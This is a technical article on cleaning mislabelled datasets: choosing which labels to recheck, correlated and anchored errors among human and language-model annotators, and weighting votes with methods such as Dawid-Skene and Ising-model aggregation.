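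The table shows four requests whose consensus label is "safe". For simplicity, all the weights are equal and each annotator's label is assumed to be 80% likely to be right.

| Labels so far | Model's probability of "safe" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "safe" | 30% | 0.53 |
| 3 "safe", 2 "unsafe" | 80% | 0.59 |
| 1 "safe" | 80% | 0.70 |
| 5 "safe" | 80% | 0.76 |

An example whose only label contradicts the model's prediction comes first for re-annotation, ahead of one that already has five labels and a split vote. The active label cleaning score uses the proportions of the votes but not their number. Given the same model prediction, it would therefore rank an example with one label equally with an example that has five matching labels, even though five matching labels are much stronger evidence.

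*ActiveLab* produced more accurate classifiers than active label cleaning in a relabelling test with 2,000 readings from a robot's sensors and simulated annotators who were wrong 20% of the time. The improvement may not come entirely from choosing better examples, because ActiveLab also combined the labels with its own weighting scheme, while the competing methods used a majority vote. Every method also collected one label per example in each round, whereas active label cleaning is meant to keep collecting labels for an example until a majority forms.

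### A staged review of a medical benchmark

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) combined a screen, blind re-annotation and expert adjudication to examine MedCalc-Bench. In this benchmark, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as one for the risk of stroke. It has 1,047 test questions and 10,053 training questions. To produce the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and a script calculated the score from them.

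The project began with an automated audit in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked every test label five times, with access to the label, the extracted facts and a web search. A label counted as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. The audit flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician reviewed seven of them and agreed with the audit on all seven. In one flagged case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script had counted the same finding twice.

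In the blind stage that followed, the same model recalculated each score five times from the notes and the question alone. At least four runs had to agree for their answer to become the new label, or three if one of the others came close. The model could also answer that the notes didn't contain enough information. This produced new labels for 887 test questions and left 160 unresolved. In 220 cases the new label differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in 66 the agreed answer was that the notes didn't contain enough information to calculate the score. These 286 cases are 27.3% of the test set. Because this figure counts all the unresolved labels as correct, Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the labels are bad.

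Three physicians worked through 50 of the 286 disputed cases, chosen from a list ranked by size of disagreement. Each case went to one physician, who usually saw neither label. The physician's answer matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the original label in 10 (20%). These percentages apply to heavily disputed cases and are a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole, because the two labels nearly coincide on most of the other questions.

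The physicians' answers also suggest that 27% is not a firm minimum. If the original label is right in 20% of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 are wrong, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the 160 unresolved questions would raise this figure, as would errors among the 601 questions on which the old and new labels agree. No physician checked a random sample of those 601, and some of their labels may well be wrong, because repeated runs of one model can all make the same mistake.

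Ye and colleagues also tested whether the new labels improve training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the label. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and the other with the recomputed ones. On the physicians' 50 questions, both started at 28% accuracy. Late in training, the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

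That gap is large partly because the two sets of labels differ most on those 50 questions. On all 887 questions with new labels, the gap was 8.7 points, and the answer key for those questions came from the same process as one copy's training labels. On three other medical test sets, the advantage was about one point.

### When the model also proposes corrections

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* gave the model a larger role in the repair. Two reviewers first checked all the formulas in 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items, and found 42.5% and 42% of them wrong, respectively. The measured accuracy of three language models was 11 to 23 percentage points higher when they were scored against the corrected formulas. The complete set of corrections also made it possible to simulate how much work screening the items first would have saved.

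In the simulation, a language model compares each sentence with its existing formula and labels the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. It also proposes a replacement for each formula labelled incorrect or uncertain. A reviewer then checks the uncertain items first, then those labelled incorrect, then the rest. With Gemma 4, the best of the three models, 90% of the formulas were correct after the reviewer had checked about 20% of the FOLIO items or 5% of the MALLS items. The reviewer would have had to check 76% to reach 90% in random order and without the model's replacements.

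Much of this saving comes from the replacements rather than the order of review. FOLIO started with 57.5% of its formulas correct, so a reviewer who checks 20% of the items can raise that to at most 77.5%. At least 12.5 percentage points of the gain must come from replacements that nobody checked. In MALLS, the reviewer can account for at most 5 of the 32 points gained.

The project also had the model write its own formula, without using the existing one, before judging. This saved less work, since with the best prompts the reviewer had to check 23% of the FOLIO items instead of 17%. Showing the existing label to a screening model is less risky than showing it to a re-annotator, because the screening model only selects which items people should check. This no longer holds if the model's replacements go into the dataset unchecked.

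The savings depend heavily on the model and on a simulated reviewer who never makes a mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the reviewer had to check 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS even with the best prompts. The project also ran the method on 213 already correct formulas, and unnecessary replacements made up to 5% of them wrong. That damage is small in a dataset where 42% of the labels are wrong, but where only 3% are wrong, unchecked replacements could do more harm than good.

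## What if the annotators are not independent?

The odds formula multiplies in one factor for each vote, which is valid only if annotators' errors are conditionally independent. That is, once we know a request's true label, learning that one annotator got it wrong doesn't change the chance that another did. Two good annotators who meet this condition will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

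Two re-annotators who are each right 80% of the time will both err on 4% of requests if their mistakes are independent, and on 20% if they always make the same ones. The correlation r between their errors measures where a pair falls between these extremes. If e is each annotator's error rate, then

share of requests on which both are wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

At r = 0.5 the share is 12%, and both annotators are right on 72% of requests. A 2–0 vote against a label is then 6 times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, down from 16 times when the annotators are independent. At a base rate of 10%, the chance that the label is wrong after such a vote falls from 64% to 40%.

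Annotators' errors can be correlated even if they never confer (a later section covers annotators who collude). In the earlier case, annotators are right 95% of the time on two thirds of the requests and 50% of the time on the rest. Their errors are independent on any given request, but over the whole dataset two annotators both err on 8.5% of requests, which gives a correlation of r = 0.28. This is because one annotator's error suggests that the request is hard, which makes the other more likely to err too.

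### Difficulty, habits and slips

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychological testing that separates three sources of error. Each annotator has a score on each item, and a higher score means a better chance of giving the right label:

score = baseline + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The term βⱼ reflects the difficulty of item j, which affects everyone who labels it. The term ρᵢ is annotator i's stable tendency, such as weak medical knowledge or a habit of treating rude requests as unsafe. The term σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary influence on occasion t, such as tiredness or a distraction.

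If N people each label an item T times, the variance of their average score around the baseline is

V(β) + V(ρ)/N + V(σ)/(N × T)

Asking the same person again increases T, which shrinks only the last term, while asking more people shrinks the last two. Neither reduces the first term, difficulty, which needs a different remedy.

| Source of error | Does it average out when one person repeats the label? | Does it average out when several people label? | What else helps |
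|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | No | No | Clearer guidelines, more context, expert adjudication |
| Stable tendency | No | Yes, if their tendencies differ | Training, choosing annotators with different backgrounds |
| Momentary slip | Yes | Yes | Shorter sessions, breaks |

A large group can still label a hard request correctly, provided that each member has a better than even chance on it.

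Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard deviation of the score was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between trials. The figure for trials is a poor measure of momentary slips, because the two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same answer. The comparison between items and annotators is more useful, although it rests on only four annotators.

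The same dataset offers better evidence about repetition. Two months after labelling, the four annotators reviewed everybody's labels and explanations blind. In the fitted models, a typical annotator disagreed with the group's consensus about 18% of the time but rejected only about 7% of their own earlier answers. On ambiguous items, the odds of disagreeing with the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds of rejecting one's own answer were about a third lower. Part of the ninefold increase follows from the definition of ambiguity, since an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. People seem to stand by most of the answers that others would call errors, so asking them again would mostly produce the same answers. Some of those answers may also be legitimate readings of an unclear sentence.

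### Can one expert stand in for several?

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) argues that asking one expert repeatedly can replace asking several, which would help in fields where experts are scarce. Forhad and Shi imagine a pool of annotators with different error rates and pick one at random for each label. The expected error rate is the average over the pool, and they argue that a single annotator with that error rate would be mathematically equivalent.

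How useful a second label is depends on how often it repeats the first label's mistakes, not just on the average error rate. Two annotators with 20% error rates and unrelated mistakes are both wrong on only 4% of requests. One annotator who labels every request twice and repeats every mistake is wrong both times on 20%, even though the average error rate is the same.

The paper also uses the Poisson distribution, a formula for rare, independent events, to calculate how quickly repeated labelling removes errors. For an annotator with a 20% error rate, it calculates a 0.1% chance that three labels are all wrong. The correct figure is 0.8% even if the errors are fully independent, because the paper uses the average number of errors in one label instead of in three. If the annotator repeats every mistake, the chance is 20%.

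Forhad and Shi acknowledge that real errors may be correlated, and point to their experiments for support. But these experiments simulated the annotator by flipping labels at random, typically 30% of them, on standard image datasets. One test made the flips more realistic by confusing similar digits, such as 7 and 1. Their method reached 84.9% accuracy on that test, compared with 70.1% without relabelling. Nobody relabelled an image by hand, though, so the experiments can't show whether a person who mistook a particular 7 for a 1 would do so again. They are better evidence for the paper's method of choosing which labels to recheck.

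Asking the same annotator again helps more when a larger share of their errors are random slips. Suppose an annotator consistently misjudges one request in six and also slips on 5% of answers, which gives the usual 80% accuracy. The majority of three answers from this person is wrong on 17% of requests, compared with 20% for a single answer. If the three answers came from different people with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, the majority would be wrong on 10%.

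Maintainers can check this with little extra annotation by giving annotators some of the same requests again a few weeks later. With two classes, an annotator who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors each time would give the same answer twice on 68% of requests. The annotator in the example would do so on about 90%. A higher repeat rate means there is less to gain from asking the same person again.

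### Anchoring

Annotators can also share errors because they have all seen the same existing label and are drawn towards it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose that annotators who can see the label accept it without thinking 30% of the time and otherwise judge as well as before. Each then rejects a wrong label 56% of the time instead of 80%, and a majority of three overturns 59% of wrong labels instead of 90%. Among the 1,500 suspects in the previous section, the vote would leave 330 errors, compared with 156 under blind re-annotation.

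Anchoring weakens the evidence from votes for the label more than the evidence from votes against it. In this example, a vote against the label still multiplies the odds of an error by 4, because only annotators who made their own judgement cast one. A vote in favour divides the odds by about 2 instead of 4. All three annotators confirm a wrong label 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% when they work blind, so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that the label is correct.

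In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how well people correct suggestions they believe come from an AI system. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure that the researchers had written. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

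People caught 82% of figures with mistyped or invented digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that had to be spotted by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of people made no clear difference, nor did the quality of the first three suggestions. Among people who had earlier answered a survey about AI, those with favourable views of it missed more errors and were less accurate.

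Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. The paper presents this as a drawback of the extra work, although the group's overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), a difference that disappeared after adjusting for other factors. For re-annotation, the low catch rate on rule-based errors is more worrying. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of that low rate is due to anchoring and how much to people misreading the tables, which many might have done anyway.

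Measuring anchoring requires a comparison group that works without suggestions. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, when they relabelled four collections of photographs. Each object was classified by at least eleven annotators, who could see a class proposed at an earlier stage. For a small set of objects, the researchers also collected labels without a proposal.

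Showing annotators the proposed class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in the COCO collection and by 7.0 points in Pascal VOC, another set of everyday photographs. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, it lowered the share by 1.8 points. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. This fits the idea that people rely on a suggestion when they are unsure. If so, anchoring is strongest on the doubtful examples that maintainers most want to recheck.

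A statistical correction then reduced the excess to 7.2 points for kitchen objects and 3.2 points for Pascal VOC. In Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the excess fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 points. The correction is useful for labels already collected from annotators who were shown a proposal, but it leaves much of the bias in place.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models don't get tired and can label examples without seeing the old label, but many of them are trained on similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard,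 which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

For maintainers who sort requests into four categories, correlated errors make agreement between annotators weaker evidence. When two annotators choose the same new category, the chance that the old label is wrong falls from the 84% calculated earlier to 75% if annotators who both err choose the same wrong category 60% of the time. It falls to 54% if they also err on the same requests more often than chance (r = 0.5). With only two classes, annotators who both err always choose the same wrong label, so the only correlation that matters is in which requests they get wrong.

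More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy had a rate of agreement on the questions they both got wrong that was about 14 points higher than that of two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared base architecture (8). A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

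Kim and colleagues also used single models to grade the others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Similarly, if a language model wrote the original labels, as GPT-4 did for much of the preference data described earlier, a second model re-annotating them will probably confirm some of the first model's mistakes.

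*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. The majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option.

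Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is a little too strong. The average model scored 0.746, and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models. Maintainers without an answer key may not know which model is best, so a vote that beats most of them has some value. The effect of correlation is clearer when the vote is compared with fifteen voters who have the same average accuracy but make independent errors, since their majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

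Some of the shared failures come from the questions. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have or a court ruling issued after their training, and one had a self-contradictory answer option. These problems count as item difficulty in the measurement model, and adding a sixteenth model would not have removed them.

### The effective number of votes

We can express the cost of correlation as a number of votes. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one vote. The average of N independent votes has variance v/N. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N instead. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

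effective number of votes = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r.

| Correlation r | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

Five votes at r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more votes at the same r never brings the equivalent above 2. Maintainers with such a panel would therefore do better to add an annotator whose errors are unrelated to the panel's than to add more votes of the same kind.

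The formula describes how much the vote share varies, which is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the example at the start of this section, r = 0.28 because a third of the requests are coin tosses, and even a huge panel is right only 83% of the time. If instead r = 0.28 because all the annotators copy one person's answer on a random 28% of requests and judge independently on the rest, a huge panel is right 94% of the time.

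To estimate r, maintainers need an expert to establish the true labels of some requests. The rate at which annotators agree is not enough, because it includes cases where both are right. For example, an expert might check 200 requests and find that two re-annotators, each 80% accurate, are both wrong on 24 of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 8, so r is about 0.5.

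### Taking dependence into account

Ignoring correlation between annotators usually leads to too much confidence in the right answer, but it can also lead to the wrong one. Suppose two people label a request "safe" and three runs of one model label it "unsafe". Each vote is 80% likely to be correct, and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. Treating the votes as independent gives an 80% chance that the request is unsafe. But if the three runs always give the same answer, they count as one vote, so the tally is 2–1 for "safe" and the chance of "unsafe" is only 20%.

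Real annotators are rarely exact copies, so a general method has to estimate how strongly each pair is linked. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let Jⱼ be 1 if annotator j votes "unsafe" and 0 if the vote is "safe". For each true label, the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

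exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of annotators. The number hⱼ reflects annotator j's own tendency to vote "unsafe". A positive Wⱼₖ means that annotators j and k tend to vote "unsafe" together, and a negative one means that they tend not to.

Bayes' rule then gives the log of the odds that the request is unsafe:

constant + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Here aⱼ is the difference between hⱼ for unsafe requests and hⱼ for safe ones, and bⱼₖ is the same difference for Wⱼₖ. If the links between annotators are equally strong for both kinds of request, every bⱼₖ is zero and the rule becomes a weighted vote. The weights account for annotators who tend to repeat each other, so they differ from the weights that independence would imply.

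The paper includes an example with three annotators in which the correct probability of one label is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%. This case is extreme because two of the three annotators are wrong most of the time. A theorem in the same paper covers annotators who are all better than chance, and an example with made-up numbers illustrates it. On safe requests, about 70% of a large panel votes "safe". On unsafe requests, the annotators tend to vote together, with 90% voting "unsafe" on seven requests out of ten and 90% voting "safe" on the other three. Each annotator is right more often than not on both kinds of request, yet the majority is wrong on 30% of the unsafe ones, however large the panel is.

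A rule that uses the pattern can do much better. Here, a 90–10 vote for "safe" suggests that the request is unsafe, because truly safe requests produce splits near 70–30. Maintainers would need to be very confident in the fitted model before overturning a 90% majority, and it would be wise to check some of these requests by hand.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method with six language models on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. They fitted the models without the true labels, which they used only to measure accuracy.

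| Way of combining the six votes | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same links for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate links for each label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The gains of 7 or 8 points over the weighted vote are large for a change that needs no new labels. But they don't show whether the best single model would have done as well, which is a reasonable question given the Colombian results. The method also needs a fair amount of data. With separate links for each label, it has to estimate 43 numbers for six annotators and 241 for fifteen, and the results in the table come from fitting it to 1,000 to 3,000 examples. A review of 1,500 suspect examples by six models is within that range, but a panel of fifteen would probably need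 the simpler version.

### Reducing shared errors

Blinding has the most direct evidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, while a control group saw none. The majority in the control group chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, and telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked blind and with up to 38% when they saw the suggestions.

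GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, so somebody who saw only the assisted labels would have concluded that it was good at the task. The suggestions didn't save time either, although the assisted groups had an extra question to answer. The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller when experts apply a clear safety policy. Hiding the label is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

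Blinding doesn't prevent errors that annotators are already prone to, such as any shared by the five blind runs of one model in the MedCalc-Bench review. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that using models from different families removes some of the overlap, but that accurate models share errors even across developers. The Colombian panel included models from twelve providers and still did worse than its best member. Manrique and colleagues found that models resembled each other more by ability than by provider, but their measure includes correct answers, on which strong models will agree whether or not they share mistakes. A mixed panel is better than repeated runs of one model, but maintainers shouldn't treat its votes as independent.

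Combining people with models looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched those of Meta's Llama model with an F1 score of 0.62, while the two models matched the blind human majority at only 0.47 and 0.44. The models evidently shared something that people did not. But the task had no answer key, so these figures measure overall agreement rather than shared errors.

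If people and models do err on different requests, combining their votes could help considerably. Suppose two votes from people have a correlation of 0.5, two votes from models also have a correlation of 0.5, and any person and any model have a correlation of 0.2. The average over the six pairs is 0.3, so the four votes are worth 2.1 independent ones. Four model votes at r = 0.5 are worth only 1.6, and adding more model votes could never raise that to 2.1. This advantage depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.2 between people and models, which maintainers can measure for their own annotators on the same expert-checked sample they use to estimate r.

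## How is annotator reliability estimated and used?

The calculations so far mostly gave every re-annotator the same accuracy and one vote. When annotators differ, each vote changes the odds by its own factor, p/(1 − p), where p is that annotator's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds that the label is wrong) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + Σ ± wᵢ, where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Here b is the base rate and wᵢ is the weight of annotator i's vote. We add wᵢ if the annotator votes against the label and subtract it if they vote for the label. The label is more likely wrong than right when the total is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush, which showed that no other rule makes fewer errors if annotators err independently, their accuracies are known and the two labels are equally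 likely beforehand.

| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

Suppose an annotator who is right 95% of the time calls a request unsafe, and two who are each right 75% of the time call it safe. The first annotator's vote has a weight of 2.94, and the other two have a combined weight of 2.20, so the request is probably unsafe (68%, if both labels were equally likely beforehand). If another annotator with 75% accuracy also calls it safe, the combined weight for safe rises to 3.30 and the chance that the request is unsafe falls to 41%.

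A simple majority vote of the expert and two weaker annotators is right 91.9% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. With these three annotators, the weighted vote always follows the expert, so it is right 95% of the time. Adding a third weaker annotator raises the weighted vote's accuracy only to 95.6%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, when errors are independent, the weighted vote is more accurate than every single member unless one member's weight at least equals the combined weight of the others.

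With two classes, an annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero, because their answers carry no information. Below one half, the weight is negative, so the vote counts for the opposite label. With K classes and evenly spread errors, Ai and colleagues' weight is ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. With four classes, the weight is zero at 25% accuracy and 0.69 at 40%. If all annotators are equally accurate, their weights are equal, so a simple majority is the best rule. Weighting therefore can't improve on a majority of repeated answers from one model.

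A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an annotator is more accurate on one class than on another. We can account for this by giving a vote for "unsafe" the weight ln(s/f), where s and f are the shares of unsafe and safe requests, respectively, that the annotator calls unsafe. One of the dentists described earlier recognised only 41% of decayed teeth but 99% of healthy ones. That dentist's report of decay has a weight of ln(0.41/0.01) = 3.7, while a report of a healthy tooth has a weight of only ln(0.99/0.59) = 0.5. For the dentist who recognised 91% of decayed teeth and 69% of healthy ones, the weights are 1.1 and 2.0. When these two disagree, the evidence favours decay, whichever of them reports it.

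### Gold questions

The most direct way to measure an annotator's accuracy is with gold questions, which are examples whose answers the maintainers already know, usually from experts. The main difficulty is the imprecision of short tests. An annotator who gets 18 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the right weight could be from 0.8 to 4.4. With 180 right out of 200, the interval is 85% to 94% and the weight is between 1.7 and 2.7. Testing 50 annotators that thoroughly would take 10,000 extra labels, more than twice the 4,500 needed to label 1,500 suspects three times.

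A perfect score on a short test is worse, because the estimated weight is infinite and that annotator outvotes everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious alternative for short tests, which uses p − ½ as the weight. This caps every weight at one half, but it also limits how much an excellent annotator can contribute. In the earlier example, the expert's vote would weigh 0.45 and the two weaker votes 0.50 together, so the weaker annotators would outvote the expert.

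They also give a Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior belief about each annotator's accuracy. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally plausible, the rule amounts to adding one right answer and one wrong answer to each score. An annotator with 20 out of 20 has a weight of ln(21/1) = 3.0, and one with 18 out of 20 has ln(19/3) = 1.8. The Bayesian rule seems the better default, since it stays close to the log-odds weight when the test is long.

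Gold questions also have to be about as hard as the suspect examples. Experts agree most readily on easy requests, so those tend to become the gold questions. In the earlier example, annotators are right 95% of the time on easy requests and 50% of the time on hard ones. A test made of easy requests would give every vote a weight of 2.94, even though votes on the hard requests carry no information.

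Low-scoring annotators are usually worth keeping, because an annotator who is right 60% of the time still adds a little evidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a small set of expert labels to calibrate a whole panel of language-model judges was usually better than using them to pick the most accurate judges.

### Learning accuracy from agreement

Maintainers can also estimate accuracy without any known answers. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If there are two classes and errors are independent, their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

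2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first agrees with each of the others on 72.5% of requests, and the other two agree with each other on 62.5%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.45 × 0.45/0.25 = 0.81, so the first annotator is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 75% of the time. Ai and colleagues similarly estimate the accuracies of language models from their agreement patterns, and the resulting votes consistently beat a simple majority in their tests.

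Dawid and Skene's algorithm, introduced for medical records, handles larger panels, missing votes and separate error rates for each class. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) describes it roughly as follows.

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each label.
2. Use the current guesses to fill in a table of error rates for each annotator: the share of apparently unsafe requests that the annotator called "unsafe", and the same for safe ones. Also work out each class's share of the requests.
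3. Use Bayes' rule, with these tables and class shares, to recalculate the probability that each request is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A request that is 70% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe request and 0.3 of a safe one.

The table shows one round for 100 requests that annotators A, B and C have all labelled.

| A | B | C | Requests | Majority | Chance of "unsafe" after one round |
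|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 26 | unsafe | 99.6% |
| unsafe | unsafe | safe | 2 | unsafe | 89% |
| unsafe | safe | unsafe | 10 | unsafe | 89% |
| safe | unsafe | unsafe | 2 | unsafe | 38% |
| unsafe | safe | safe | 3 | safe | 23% |
| safe | unsafe | safe | 6 | safe | 2% |
| safe | safe | unsafe | 24 | safe | 2% |
| safe | safe | safe | 27 | safe | 0.1% |

The majority calls 40 requests unsafe and 60 safe. Measured against those guesses, A recognises 95% of both kinds. B recognises 75% of the unsafe requests and 90% of the safe ones, and C recognises 95% of the unsafe ones but only 60% of the safe ones. For the two requests that only A calls safe, the odds of "unsafe" are

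(40/60) × (0.05/0.95) × (0.75/0.10) × (0.95/0.40) = 0.625

which is a probability of 38%. The algorithm therefore overturns a 2–1 majority, mainly because A is reliable and C calls so many safe requests unsafe. On the three requests that only A calls unsafe, it keeps the majority's answer. C rarely misses an unsafe request, so a vote for "safe" from C is strong evidence. A second round lowers the 38% to 25%.

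Sinha and colleagues' faster version rounds each probability to 0 or 1 before the next round. It converged up to 7.8 times faster than the original on standard datasets, with similar accuracy.

### When the estimates go wrong

The Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes that annotators err independently. If most of them make the same mistake, the algorithm gives the highest reliability to the wrong people. Suppose A is always right, while B and C share a misunderstanding that makes them, and therefore the majority, wrong on the same 20% of requests. Measured against the majority, A appears to be right 80% of the time and B and C 100%, so further rounds don't correct the mistake. The votes alone can't show who is wrong, but a few gold questions on the disputed requests would.

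The votes fit two sets of accuracies equally well. In the three-annotator calculation, (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.81 gives the first annotator an accuracy of either 95% or 5%, with the other two at 75% or 25% respectively. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in the assumed true labels and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. To choose between the two solutions, Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, assume that average accuracy is above one half. This is reasonable for ordinary annotators, and starting the estimation from the majority vote usually leads to the same solution. The assumption fails if most of the panel is hostile or has misread the instructions and reversed the labels.

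Dawid-Skene also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item of a given class. Gao and Zhou analyse a case where this is false. Half of the annotators are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on a rarer type, and the other half do the reverse. They prove that the majority vote's error rate falls much faster than Dawid-Skene's as the panel grows, because Dawid-Skene gives nearly all the weight to the experts on the common type.

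This result is less damaging for small panels than it sounds. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests are of the rare type and each request gets votes from five annotators of each kind. Dawid-Skene would in effect count only the votes of annotators who are experts on common requests. It would be right about 94% of the time on common requests and about half the time on rare ones, while a simple majority would be right 84% of the time on both. Dawid-Skene is better overall, but it would be a poor choice if the rare requests were the dangerous ones. Estimating reliability separately for each topic avoids the problem if each topic has enough labels.

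Dawid-Skene can lose its advantage over a plain average when labels are scarce. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined language models' ratings of texts, given on scales of up to five points, and tested how well the results matched the human ranking. For 1,600 news summaries and a panel of five models, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.555 for Dawid-Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the figures were 0.529 and 0.526. Across 30 random panels of five models, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain average on all three datasets when only 50 items were available.

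On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 entries. Ahn's own method describes a judge with five numbers, one for reliability and four for how the judge uses the scale, and it scored 0.550 on the 50 summaries. With two classes, each table has only two independent numbers, so the shortage of labels is less severe, but it still matters when many people each label a few examples. If 100 annotators share the 4,500 labels for the 1,500 suspects, each labels 45 requests, and each row of an annotator's table is estimated from perhaps 22 of them, whose true labels are themselves uncertain. Three language models that each label all 1,500 suspects don't have this problem.

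Maintainers can roughly estimate whether weighting is worthwhile without expert labels. Ahn calculates each judge's average correlation with the rest of the panel, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The ratio is higher when some judges agree with the panel much less than others do, and panels with a higher ratio tended to gain more from Ahn's weighting. Across 60 random panels, the rank correlation between the ratio and the gain over a plain average was 0.73 on one dataset and 0.61 on another.

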